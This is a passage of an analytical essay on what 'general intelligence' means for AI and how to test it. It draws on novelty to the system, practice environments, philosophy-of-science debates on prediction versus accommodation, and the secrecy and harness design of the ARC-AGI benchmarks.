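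Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that any scale of general intelligence is adequate. They imagine someone dividing all of cognition into types of task, weighting the types, scoring a system on each and combining the scores into one number, such as 3.56. They argue that there will always be another model that is about as plausible and gives a very different number. Human vision, for example, takes a great deal of processing, but it isn't clear that it should count toward the same number as solving verbal puzzles, and leaving it out would exclude much of what people's brains do. They conclude that general intelligence varies by degree along a very large number of dimensions, and that any way of combining them into one is arbitrary.

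Leike and Hutter proved something like this for one family of measures. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue for it much more broadly but less rigorously, since they don't examine every possible way of choosing weights. They don't think all comparisons are arbitrary, and they accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible standard.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view conflicts more directly with the 2021 measure over mistakes on easy tasks. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, with errors that hardly any person would make. They hold that such errors don't by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues hold that failing easy tasks while solving hard ones makes a system less general. Suppose a model proves new theorems but can't count the chairs in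 a photograph. The model has a real gap if counting chairs is easy by a standard that suits machines as well as people, but the mistake is weak evidence about its generality if the task is easy only for creatures with human eyes. Settling the disagreement therefore requires a scale of difficulty that isn't based only on what people find easy or hard.

### Are people general?

LeCun thinks that even human intelligence, the standard example of general intelligence, is not general. In a 2019 interview that Yampolskiy quotes, he argued that people overlook their blind spots, saying they think they are general "because we're general of all the things that we can apprehend". In a talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called human intelligence "quite specialized" and the term AGI a misnomer.

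LeCun's best example concerns the optic nerve, which carries signals from the eye to the brain along about a million fibres. Suppose a surgeon cuts the nerve of a newborn child and inserts a device that shuffles the fibres into a random but fixed order. The brain still receives the same information. LeCun is confident that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points on the retina. A learning program that made no assumptions about neighbours would perform the same with either arrangement, though perhaps not very well.

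In December 2025 Yann LeCun dismissed the idea of general intelligence on a podcast. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Particle.news' *Musk Backs Hassabis in Public Clash With LeCun Over 'General Intelligence'* summarises Hassabis's argument that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argued that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program, so they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He accepted that any real system has to specialise to some extent, but The Decoder quotes him describing brains as "in fact extremely general".

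The distinction between general and universal intelligence is a good one. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about AI, illustrates it with human abilities. People did not evolve to fly or to live in the deep sea, yet they have built machines that fly faster than a falcon and dive deeper than a whale. They still can't learn to play chess as well as the best programs, so they are not universal, but they are far more general than Deep Blue. Yampolskiy concludes that people are not general, because he defines a general agent as one that can learn anything any other agent can learn. People fail that test, since no one can learn to recover a password from the sound of typing, as some programs do. But this definition uses "general" to mean "universal", which is the confusion Hassabis complained about.

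The appeal to Turing machines is weaker. With unlimited time and memory, a person with a pencil could carry out any program, but so could a simple computer that nobody would call intelligent. What people can learn in a lifetime is more informative, and LeCun's objection was partly about efficiency. Hassabis's distinction also doesn't address LeCun's objection to using "general" for human-level intelligence.

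The weights determine how specialised people seem. There are so many ways to shuffle a million fibres that specifying one takes about 18.5 million bits. If every arrangement counted equally, ordinary sight would be a tiny share of the total and people would be almost completely specialised. Legg and Hutter's weighting gives each shuffled arrangement almost no weight. All of them together would count for roughly as much as ordinary sight, because a program needs only a few extra instructions to shuffle the fibres at random. People would then lose perhaps half of the credit available for seeing, which is a serious limitation but doesn't make them narrow.

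Under the unforeseen-tasks definition, a machine can count as general because its engineers didn't think of enough tasks. If LeCun is right about what people can apprehend, people count as general because their judges didn't think of enough tasks either. Relying on the judges' imagination is less damaging to a definition, since the same judges will give two identical machines the same verdict. But it favours systems that share the judges' blind spots, and a machine whose best abilities lay outside human understanding would seem narrower than it was.

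Examiners could avoid relying on their own imaginations by generating environments at random, as Legg and Hutter suggested, although they would still have to choose a reference machine. People might not do very well on such a test. Legg and Hutter noted that much of the human brain is specialised for handling signals from human senses, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might already compare quite well with the brain.

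## New to the engineers or new to the system?

The *Noema* definition requires a task to be new to the designers, but a definition could instead require it to be new to the system. For Sanghi and Dowe's program the two conditions were nearly the same, because they had written every rule in it themselves. A large model, however, may have trained on a task its designers never saw, because nobody has read or looked at most of its training data. One public collection of web images, LAION-400M, contains about 400 million pictures with captions. Looking at them all, at one a second without sleeping, would take a person nearly 13 years.

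A task can therefore surprise the engineers and still be familiar to the model. It can also be one that the engineers fully expected but that the model has hardly met:

| | The training data covers it | The training data hardly covers it |
|---|---|---|
| **The engineers foresaw it** | making a pivot table in Excel | naming a wormsnake in a photograph |
| **The engineers didn't foresee it** | working out where someone took a photograph (perhaps) | listing equiantonyms |

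AI companies now pay for copies of Excel where models can practise making pivot tables, so that task is familiar to both the engineers and the models. The people who build image models also expect them to have to name animals, but the wormsnake, a small American snake, is one of the rarest things in the picture collections that researchers have searched.

The photograph example comes from *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, in the analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis. OpenAI's model o3 could zoom in on a picture, reason about what it contained and work out the location, which it "was not explicitly trained for". The web is full of captioned pictures of places, so the training data presumably covered much of what o3 needed. It is also unclear whether the task was unforeseen, because OpenAI introduced a related test, Country211, with its image model CLIP in 2021. In that test, a model has to name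 the country where someone took a photograph, though finding the exact spot by zooming in is arguably a different task.

"Equiantonyms" were probably new to both the engineers and the models in 2023. *Noema* then published the word with an explanation, and people discussed the article online. The training data for a later model may well include this material, whether or not the model's engineers have read any of it.

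The photograph and the equiantonyms count under the unforeseen-tasks definition, whereas the wormsnake and the equiantonyms count if a task must be new to the system. Chollet's stricter notion, developer-aware generalization, requires both kinds of novelty, so only the equiantonyms qualify. Novelty to the system seems the better criterion in both disputed cases, the photograph and the wormsnake. The engineers may have been surprised by the photograph only because they hadn't looked through their own data, and an engineer's foresight doesn't make a wormsnake easier to recognise for a model that has hardly ever seen one.

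### A horse with stripes

A zebra example on Jina AI's blog shows why it is hard to say what is new to a system. Suppose a model was trained without any pictures of zebras or the word "zebra". Someone tells it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, then asks it to pick out the zebras in a set of photographs. The writer accepts that current models do this well but doubts that it goes beyond their training, which already covered horses and stripes.

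A model like CLIP turns each picture and each caption into a long list of numbers. Engineers train it so that a picture's numbers are close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To classify a new photograph, the model compares it with several captions, such as "a photo of a horse" and "a photo of a horse with stripes", and picks the closest. If the model has learned how horses affect the numbers and how stripes affect them, a zebra should end up near the second caption, even though there were no zebras in training.

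Knowing the parts doesn't guarantee this. A model that checked for a horse and stripes, but not whether the stripes were on the horse, would mistake a brown horse behind a striped fence for a zebra.

The writer's standard is also too strict, since almost nothing would be new under it. A novelist uses words she already knew, and a new mathematical proof uses familiar rules of inference. But calling every new combination a new task would be too generous, because every long multiplication on a pocket calculator would then count.

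It is more sensible to ask whether the system's training data included this *way* of combining things. If the training captions included thousands like "a cat with spots" and "a teapot with flowers", then the zebra is a new example of a familiar task, putting a pattern on an object. If every caption had been a single noun, recognising the zebra would be much more impressive. Web training data certainly includes captions of the first sort, so the writer is probably right about the zebra. Novelty to the system seems to be a matter of degree, though, and equiantonyms are harder to classify. They combine finding opposites with counting letters, and people have long set word puzzles with two conditions, so the task may be less new than its name suggests.

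Nobody can run the zebra experiment on an ordinary web-trained model, because its training data already includes many examples of zebras. "Zebra" is one of the thousand categories in ImageNet, the best-known test of image recognition. To run it, someone would first have to remove every zebra from the training data and train a new model on the rest.

### How often the model had seen it

Researchers can more easily count how often the subject of a test appears in the training data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, did this for 4,029 concepts from 27 tests of image models. Most were things, such as goldfish, but some were activities, such as brushing teeth. They searched five collections of 3 million to 400 million captioned pictures each, and counted a picture only if the caption mentioned the concept and a separate program detected it in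 the image. They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, 10 that matched pictures to text and 24 that generated pictures from text.

Performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the count. If *n* is the number of training pictures that show a concept, then roughly

performance = *a* + *b* × log(*n*),

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the test. Suppose that going from 100 pictures of ocarinas to 1,000 raises accuracy by ten percentage points. The next ten points then require 10,000 pictures, and the ten after that require 100,000. This is a slow way to learn, and more than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the training data.

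One possible explanation is that common concepts also have more training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues took a collection of 200 million pictures, removed the 50 million most similar to the test pictures and studied models trained on the rest. These models did much worse, but how often a concept appeared in the training data still predicted how well they did on it. The same pattern appeared in models trained only on 30 million artificial pictures and captions.

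They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake, eggnog and the tropical kingbird. All 40 models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, some by as much as 20 percentage points. The gap narrowed among the larger models, which gained about 1.6 points on the rare concepts for every point they gained on ImageNet.

Udandarao and colleagues concluded that the models' success was not really zero-shot generalization, because the test concepts were already in the training data. This is a fair criticism of how people used the term. In these tests, "zero-shot" meant only that nobody had trained the model on the test's own examples, but readers could easily take it to mean that the tested concepts, such as goldfish, were absent from the training data.

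The study is less relevant to the zebra example, where the model gets a description. Asking for an ocarina by name partly tests vocabulary, since a person who didn't know the word couldn't draw one either. Udandarao and colleagues did ask image generators for rare things using prompts written by other AI models. They note that descriptive prompts generally help, but the generators still made many mistakes. These were image models from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now mostly of historical interest and don't establish how far a current language model can go beyond its data.

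### Intelligence as adaptation

Pei Wang makes novelty to the system part of the definition of intelligence. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources".

A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it already has a procedure that solves it perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has enough time and memory to run that procedure. An ordinary sorting program has both, so it needs no intelligence to sort. Wang's intelligent system has limited memory and speed. New tasks can arrive at any moment, and each has to be finished in time to be useful. The system must also be open, meaning that people can ask it for anything they can express in a form it accepts, even if the request is beyond its present skills. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is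 "having a constant and invariant ability", like an animal's instinct.

This doesn't refer to what the engineers imagined. If they foresee a task but don't give the system a procedure for it, the system's knowledge is still insufficient. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) interprets "open" to mean that nobody should specify the content of the tasks before the system has been developed. That interpretation would make the designers relevant again, but it is stricter than Wang's requirement that the content of the tasks be unrestricted.

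Wang also says that adaptation is the attempt, not the result. A system that adjusts sensibly to its past experience is adapting, even if the future differs from that experience and the adjustment makes things worse. A published reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), suggests that success at tasks should count for slightly more. That seems right, at least for general intelligence as people usually discuss it, which involves competence across many kinds of tasks. A system that constantly revised its beliefs but never accomplished anything would lack that competence.

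A language model fits this definition awkwardly. It can adjust to what a user says during a conversation, but unless somebody saves notes or trains it further, the next conversation starts from the same state. Whether this adjustment counts as adapting depends on whether the system is the model alone or the model together with the conversation, since only the conversation changes.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes Wang's definition as among the closest to a consensus. This seems optimistic, since the psychologists Gignac and Szodorai reject adaptation as the mark of intelligence in *Defining intelligence* (2024). They point out that skin adapts to sunlight by tanning and that birds migrate partly by instinct. Neither example works well against Wang's definition. It covers only information-processing systems, which excludes skin, and it counts only changes that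 a system's own experience produces during its lifetime, which excludes inherited instincts.

### Intelligence or achievement

Gignac and Szodorai agree with Wang that novelty to the system is essential. They define artificial intelligence as an artificial system's maximal capacity to achieve a *novel* goal by computation. In a proper test, the person or machine has had no exposure to the task and ideally doesn't even know what type of question to expect. Achievement is what someone has learned to do in a field through teaching or practice, and expertise is an exceptionally high level of achievement.

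Gignac and Szodorai's best example is about memory. A typical adult can repeat back about seven digits after hearing them once. Two college students practised this for roughly 250 hours and reached 68 and 82 digits, and one got to 106 after another 350 hours. These gains don't show that the students had become ten times as intelligent. Gignac and Szodorai also cite research in which people who trained on digits didn't even improve at remembering letters.

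On this view, exams for lawyers and doctors are achievement tests because candidates study for them. A language model that passes such an exam after training on similar material has also shown achievement. Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that the evidence was stronger for artificial achievement and expertise than for artificial intelligence.

The distinction is useful but less sharp than they suggest. To illustrate objective scoring, they describe a vocabulary question that asks what "ambiguous" means. Only someone who has met the word can answer it, so it measures past learning, yet psychologists put similar questions in intelligence tests. Law exams usually describe cases that the candidate has never seen. Both kinds of test mix old knowledge with new problems, in different proportions.

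A follow-up, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models*, examines whether related abilities in language models indicate artificial general intelligence or only achievement. It reports that models with more parameters, the internal numbers adjusted in training, have greater general ability. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists treat this as evidence of general intelligence. The same pattern is harder to interpret in models, because a larger model may be better at solving new problems or may have retained more of what it read, and either would raise its scores on many tests at once.

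Requiring "no exposure" also faces a version of the foresight objection. Suppose teams A and B each train a model, and B's training text has one extra page explaining how to solve a puzzle. By chance the page has no effect, and the two finished models are byte-identical. Only A's model would get credit for solving the puzzle, because B's has been exposed to it. Likewise, a woman who saw the puzzle when she was three and remembers nothing about it would get no credit for solving it. To avoid this, the condition has to concern what the system has retained rather than what it was exposed to. This is close to what Chollet's formulas measure, and just as hard to check.

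### Practice environments

The worry so far has been that models have seen more than their engineers realise. The engineers also foresee more tasks every year, because their companies now pay people to think of them. For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain asked 18 people from AI companies and their suppliers about this practice.

The suppliers build reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a place for a model to practise, such as a copy of a website, together with the actions the model can take there. Each task has an instruction and a grader, usually a program. The model tries the task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and training makes the successful strategies more likely. In a copy of Airbnb, a model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates. In a copy of Excel, it might have to make a pivot table of revenue by region.

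Most of the early tasks were in mathematics and programming, but office tasks are increasing quickly. A task typically costs between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, though one interviewee put a good copy of a complicated product like Slack at around $300,000. Barber and Denain also cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. These figures come mostly from people who sell or buy the environments, but clearly many people are now employed to foresee tasks.

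The model must also already be able to do the tasks occasionally. If every attempt fails, the training has nothing to reinforce, so several interviewees wanted an initial success rate of at least 2% or 3%. One person suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. This training therefore often makes a model reliable at something it could already do occasionally, rather like the students with their digits.

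### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks all this practice reveals a weakness. People don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might ever use. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that there is little point in teaching models Excel beforehand if they will soon be able to learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't (Patel, 2025).

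Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that a human assistant wouldn't need one training programme for this laboratory's slides and then another for the next small task. He thinks nobody can automate even one job by building in a fixed set of skills, because jobs are full of such tasks and they change from day to day.

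Patel answers two objections. One is that companies only need to give their models enough practice to produce an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn as people do. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that researchers have failed to solve for decades. He adds that companies are teaching models to make PowerPoint slides, which isn't necessary for automating AI research, so they evidently expect their models to go on learning poorly. This inference is weak, since a company may also want to sell its current model to people who make slides.

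The other objection is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. The efficiency objection seems the stronger of the two. A hospital might train all its new nurses to use its records system even though each of them could work it out alone, and nobody would take the course as evidence that nurses can't learn. It would be more worrying if the nurses needed another course after every minor change to the system's layout.

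In a February 2026 interview, Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why companies build these environments. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Holds Across Pre-Training and RL*, an unsigned summary of the conversation, Amodei said the aim was for models to generalize from practice in many environments, not to cover every skill. Pretraining on a broad range of text has the same aim. His example was GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on web text, which generalized to linear regression.

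The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* says more bluntly that practice clearly works and learning on the fly doesn't. That supports the companies' decision, but it also largely supports Patel's point about what models couldn't yet do. The commentary also reports Amodei's reply that there is plenty of generalization.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives some support to Amodei's view. He wrote that models trained on puzzles with checkable answers "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans", such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps (quoted in Willison, 2025). Those strategies could help with tasks the models hadn't practised. But one supplier told Barber and Denain that practice on mathematics tasks doesn't transfer as well to other abilities, though this was an impression and not a measurement.

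### Does practice make a model less general?

Suppose a model can do 1,000 tasks, of which its engineers foresaw 400. The company then hires people to write practice environments for 500 of the other 600 tasks, and for 200 tasks the model couldn't do. After training, the model can do all 1,200 tasks, but only 100 of them are still unforeseen. By the unforeseen-tasks definition, it has lost most of its claim to general intelligence, even though it can do 200 more tasks than before.

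Defining novelty relative to the system gives the same count, since only 100 of the tasks are still unpractised. But someone who uses this definition needn't say that the model has become less intelligent. A man who learns Portuguese doesn't become worse at learning languages. An examiner who wants to know how quickly he learns a new one has to test him on a language he doesn't know, which is hard to find after he has learned forty. In the same way, practice uses up the tasks that could have shown that a model generalizes, whether or not it generalizes well.

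Practice could still make a model less general if training on office work damaged its other abilities, or more general if something it learned in Excel helped it use an accounting program it had never seen. Researchers could check for either effect by testing the model on unpractised tasks before and after the training. If its scores on those tasks stay the same, it has only gained achievement, in Gignac and Szodorai's sense.

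The companies are best placed to run this experiment because they know which programs their models used in training. But they would have to leave some valuable software out of the training to use as a test, and their model would then be slightly worse at the work customers want to pay for.

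## Unforeseen tasks as a test rather than a definition

A company may keep an accounting program out of its model's training so that it can test the model on that program later. The company is treating success at an unfamiliar task as evidence of general ability, but it needn't believe that unfamiliarity is part of what makes an ability general. A defender of the unforeseen-tasks definition can retreat to the same view, that general intelligence is a property of the system and success at a task its designers did not foresee is only a good sign that the system has it.

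This retreat answers the foresight objection. Suppose an examiner knows that team A listed fifty tasks but not what it did with the list. She has some reason to suspect the team prepared its model for those tasks, so she may reasonably trust team B's results more. If she then finds the list in a drawer, untouched since before training began, she should trust both results equally, even though A's model hasn't changed.

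Philosophers of science have argued for almost two centuries about a similar question, whether a theory gains more support from predicting a fact than from fitting one its author already knew.

### Predicting a fact or fitting it

A theory accommodates a fact if scientists built the theory to fit it, and predicts the fact if they didn't. Predictivism is the view that prediction supports a theory more than accommodation does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts an early quarrel between William Whewell, who held that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance, and John Stuart Mill, who thought such successes would impress only "the ignorant vulgar". Whewell, Mill and the later philosophers in this debate were writing about theories. The comparisons with engineers that follow, which replace the theory with a system and the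 fact with a task, are not theirs.

Patrick Maher's thought experiment makes a strong case for predictivism. A woman watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts heads for the hundredth. A man writes down predictions for all hundred tosses before the first one, also with heads for the hundredth, and his first 99 turn out to be right. Most people would bet on his prediction for the last toss but not on hers. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so he almost certainly has a reliable method, whereas anyone can recite results they have just seen.

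When a system answers 99 questions correctly because its engineers stored the answers, a customer can't use that record to predict whether it will answer the hundredth. But if the engineers had no idea what the questions would be, 99 right answers are good evidence that the system's method will work again.

Marc Lange altered the example so that the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. It then hardly matters who predicted the tosses and who only watched them, because anyone can see the pattern. Unforeseen tasks likewise hardly matter for testing a program that is simple enough to inspect. Someone who has proved that a sorting procedure works for every list doesn't need to try it on lists that nobody foresaw.

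Maher's view is a form of weak predictivism, which holds that prediction matters as a sign of something else, such as a reliable method. Strong predictivists think prediction is better in itself, but even they claim only that it gives a theory more support. They don't say that part of what makes a theory true is that its author didn't use the evidence. The *Noema* definition makes that kind of claim about general intelligence, so it goes further than either form of predictivism.

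### The scientist's biography

Many philosophers object that predictivism makes the support for a theory depend on its author's biography. Jarrett Leplin wrote that a theorist's "hopes, expectations, knowledge, intentions, or whatever" don't seem relevant enough to a theory's standing to play such a central role. This closely resembles the foresight objection, with a scientist in place of the engineer.

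Karl Popper thought a prediction was novel only if nobody knew the fact when the scientist constructed the theory. This was a problem because the support for a theory would then depend on when somebody made the observation. Elie Zahar and John Worrall suggested asking instead whether the scientist *used* the fact to build the theory. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit was slightly odd, but on Zahar's account Einstein didn't use this to construct general relativity, so it could still count as a success for his theory.

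Worrall's answer, applied to engineers, is that what they knew or expected matters only if it affected the system. That makes team A's list irrelevant, because the team didn't use it. Sanghi and Dowe did use their knowledge of Fibonacci sequences, so their program's success at continuing one is poor evidence of anything more general.

Worrall later refined this answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He asks whether the scientist *needed* the fact to build the theory, which depends on the theory and the evidence and no longer on the scientist's life. His example is light from a sodium lamp, which makes a pattern of bright and dark fringes after passing through two slits. The theory that light is a wave doesn't specify the wavelength, so a physicist has to work it out from the fringes. The completed theory then fits the fringes, but this supports it only if there is separate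 evidence that light is a wave. If the physicist then correctly predicts the pattern from a single slit, that success supports the wave theory itself.

Practice in a copy of Excel plays a similar role to the two-slit fringes. If a model then makes good pivot tables, a customer learns that it can make pivot tables but gains little new reason to think it picks up office software easily. Success with an accounting program it had never used would give the customer such a reason.

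Here too, a model may use examples of a task in training without needing them. Suppose a model's training text includes a thousand chess problems with solutions. If the company trains a second model without them and it solves new chess problems just as well, then the first model didn't need the solutions, and its skill at chess is still evidence of a more general ability. This criterion is clear, but checking it means paying to train another model.

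Deborah Mayo's work explains why engineers' preparations matter. In her view, evidence supports a hypothesis if the hypothesis has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. A teacher who calculates a class's average mark builds her hypothesis to fit the marks, yet the marks support it as strongly as possible, because a wrong average would not fit them. So building something to fit the evidence isn't always a fault. By analogy, a task is a severe test of general intelligence if a narrow system would probably fail it. A narrow system can pass more easily if engineers prepare it for the task, and a designer's foresight is relevant only as a sign that they may have done so.

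### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober's *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004) gives a statistical reason to be wary of accommodation. Measurements contain errors, so even a true theory won't fit them perfectly. A scientist who insists on fitting every measurement also fits the errors. This is called overfitting, and it produces a theory that predicts badly.

Their example has two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor proposes a theory after seeing part of the data, then predicts the rest accurately. Annie Accommodator sees all of it before proposing hers. Whether anyone should expect Penny's theory to do better in future depends on what else they know. If she and Annie have proposed the same theory, there is obviously no difference. If the theories differ but other people can inspect them, those people can often check for overfitting directly. The statistician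 Hirotugu Akaike showed how to estimate a model's predictive accuracy by

log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − *k*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a straight line, which has two, gives a logarithm of −20, and a wiggly curve with nine gives −15. The curve fits the data better, but it scores −24 and the line scores −22, so the line should predict better, whoever proposed it and whenever they did so. Penny's success is extra evidence only for people who can't make this comparison. It suggests to them that she has not overfitted.

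Teams A and B correspond to the case where both scientists propose the same theory. Anyone who knows that the models are identical can ignore how the teams arrived at them. But examiners can rarely inspect a large model well enough to tell how it will do on new tasks, and counting its parameters may not help. *What is overfitting* (2021), which also connects machine learning to this philosophical debate, discusses "benign" overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data exactly and still does well on new data. Examiners are therefore usually like someone who can't compare Penny's theory with Annie's, so it is useful for them to know what the engineers prepared for.

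The examiner could ask the designers whether they foresaw a task, but they may not know everything in their training data, and they may not be honest. *State of the field* describes a scientist who pretends to have predicted results that she already had, and quotes Michael Gardner's view that such a lie would be "akin to fabricating experimental results". An AI company could mislead people in the same way by falsely claiming that its model had never encountered a task.

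Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that scientists who already have their data when they think of a hypothesis are less likely to have tampered with the data to suit it than scientists who made a prediction first. A company that has announced its model will do well has an incentive to tamper with the results, which is a good reason for someone else to run the test.

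### Keeping the puzzles secret

A hidden test deals with both worries about honesty, because an outsider chooses the tasks and keeps them from the designers until the system is finished. Nobody has to rely on the designers' account of what they foresaw. Chollet's ARC tests work roughly like this.

The original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few examples, typically three, of one grid turning into another. The solver has to find the rule and apply it correctly to a new grid within two attempts. For example, the rule might be to keep the largest shape and erase everything else. People wrote all the puzzles and gave each its own rule, so that studying one would not reveal the answer to another. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

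Chollet and colleagues describe three degrees of secrecy for the harder successor, ARC-AGI-2:

- Public puzzles, which anyone can study.
- 120 semi-private puzzles, which the foundation uses to test commercial models and to give competition entrants their running scores. These puzzles pass through the companies' own computers, so a company could in principle keep copies.
- 120 fully private puzzles, which decide the final results of the annual competition. Entrants submit a program without seeing them.

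A separate set for the final results makes sense because each running score reveals a little about the puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) counts 17,789 entries from 1,430 teams in that year's competition. Suppose that 1,000 programs each have an even chance of solving any puzzle, and their mistakes are independent. On a set of 100 puzzles, the luckiest program will probably score about 66%, although it is no better than the others. On a fresh set, it would score about 50%. Mayo discusses the same problem in a study that compared so many aspects of infants' upbringing with their later behaviour that some were bound to match by chance.

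Secrecy didn't stop entrants from guessing what kinds of rule the puzzles would use. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winning program in the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of operations that its designers had written by hand. Most competitors used similar methods for the next three years. Sanghi and Dowe had done something comparable with intelligence tests, though they could read old tests first.

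### Practising for a known format

Later systems could prepare much more thoroughly. The winning team in the 2025 competition, from NVIDIA, solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a model trained on many artificial ones. Chollet and colleagues wrote in their technical report on the competition that the leading commercial models were probably benefiting from a new sort of overfitting. The private puzzles were so similar to the public ones that a model with enough knowledge of the public format could do well on them, even though it had not memorised them.

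*ARC-AGI-3* explains how a company could bring this about. The company asks a model to invent more puzzles, solve them and check the solutions with a program, then trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, the private set may contain little that is unlike what the model has practised. The test then no longer requires much adaptation, even though nobody has seen the private puzzles and every rule in them may be new to the engineers.

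The evidence that this has happened is suggestive, and consists mainly of Gemini 3's unprompted use of the test's colour code. Chollet and colleagues also see real progress in the models' ability to adapt to puzzles that differ somewhat from their training, so a high score may reflect both practice and improved reasoning.

### ARC-AGI-3

To make preparation harder, the foundation replaced the grid puzzles with small games in March 2026. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a square or undo a move. Nobody explains the controls or the aim. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned and count for more. In a game with five levels, the last is worth five times as much as the first, and a player who completes only the first four can get at most two-thirds of the full score.

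The foundation set up a studio to make the games. It tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public, ten per game, and kept only those that at least two people finished. The studio also ran programs that pressed buttons at random, to check that luck was not enough to win the later levels. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that somebody finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48%.

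Only 25 games are public, and 110 are secret, half semi-private and half fully private. But ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. The secret games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways. The foundation never uses public games for official scores. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human players' moves.

At release, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models on the semi-private games, at 0.50%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives different figures from launch day, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 0.37% and Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. The foundation had since revised the scoring but not the games. It originally compared models with the second-best of ten players and now uses roughly the median player among those who finished a level, which presumably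 accounts for most of the difference.

By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. The foundation credited better reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the test's release and could have trained it on similar games. It also reports results from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though his test can't establish what Anthropic did. If he is right, keeping the individual games secret protected the test less than it seemed to.

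### What the harness adds

A language model only receives and produces text, so it needs software called a harness to play a game. The harness describes each state of the game, passes on the model's moves and controls how much of the earlier play the model can see. It may also supply tools or advice. When the foundation introduced ARC-AGI-3, it used a plain harness with the same short instructions for every model, so that the scores wouldn't reflect special preparation.

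OpenAI thought this harness was too plain. Its models reason in private before they answer, and the harness discarded that reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and its brief notes on them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and a summary replaced the old material when the record grew too long (this is called compaction). The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

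Chollet accepted this kind of help, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He drew the line between harnesses that somebody made for the test, or that contain knowledge of its format, and general settings that any customer can use. This is a sensible place for it. A general way of keeping notes contains no solution to any of the games, although people designed it. (The comparison in The Decoder's headline is less sound, since OpenAI's 38.3% came from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% from the harder semi-private ones.)

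When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation tested it both ways on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the plain version the Standard harness. In this version, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its private reasoning and uses compaction. Both of Astra's best scores were records:

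| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

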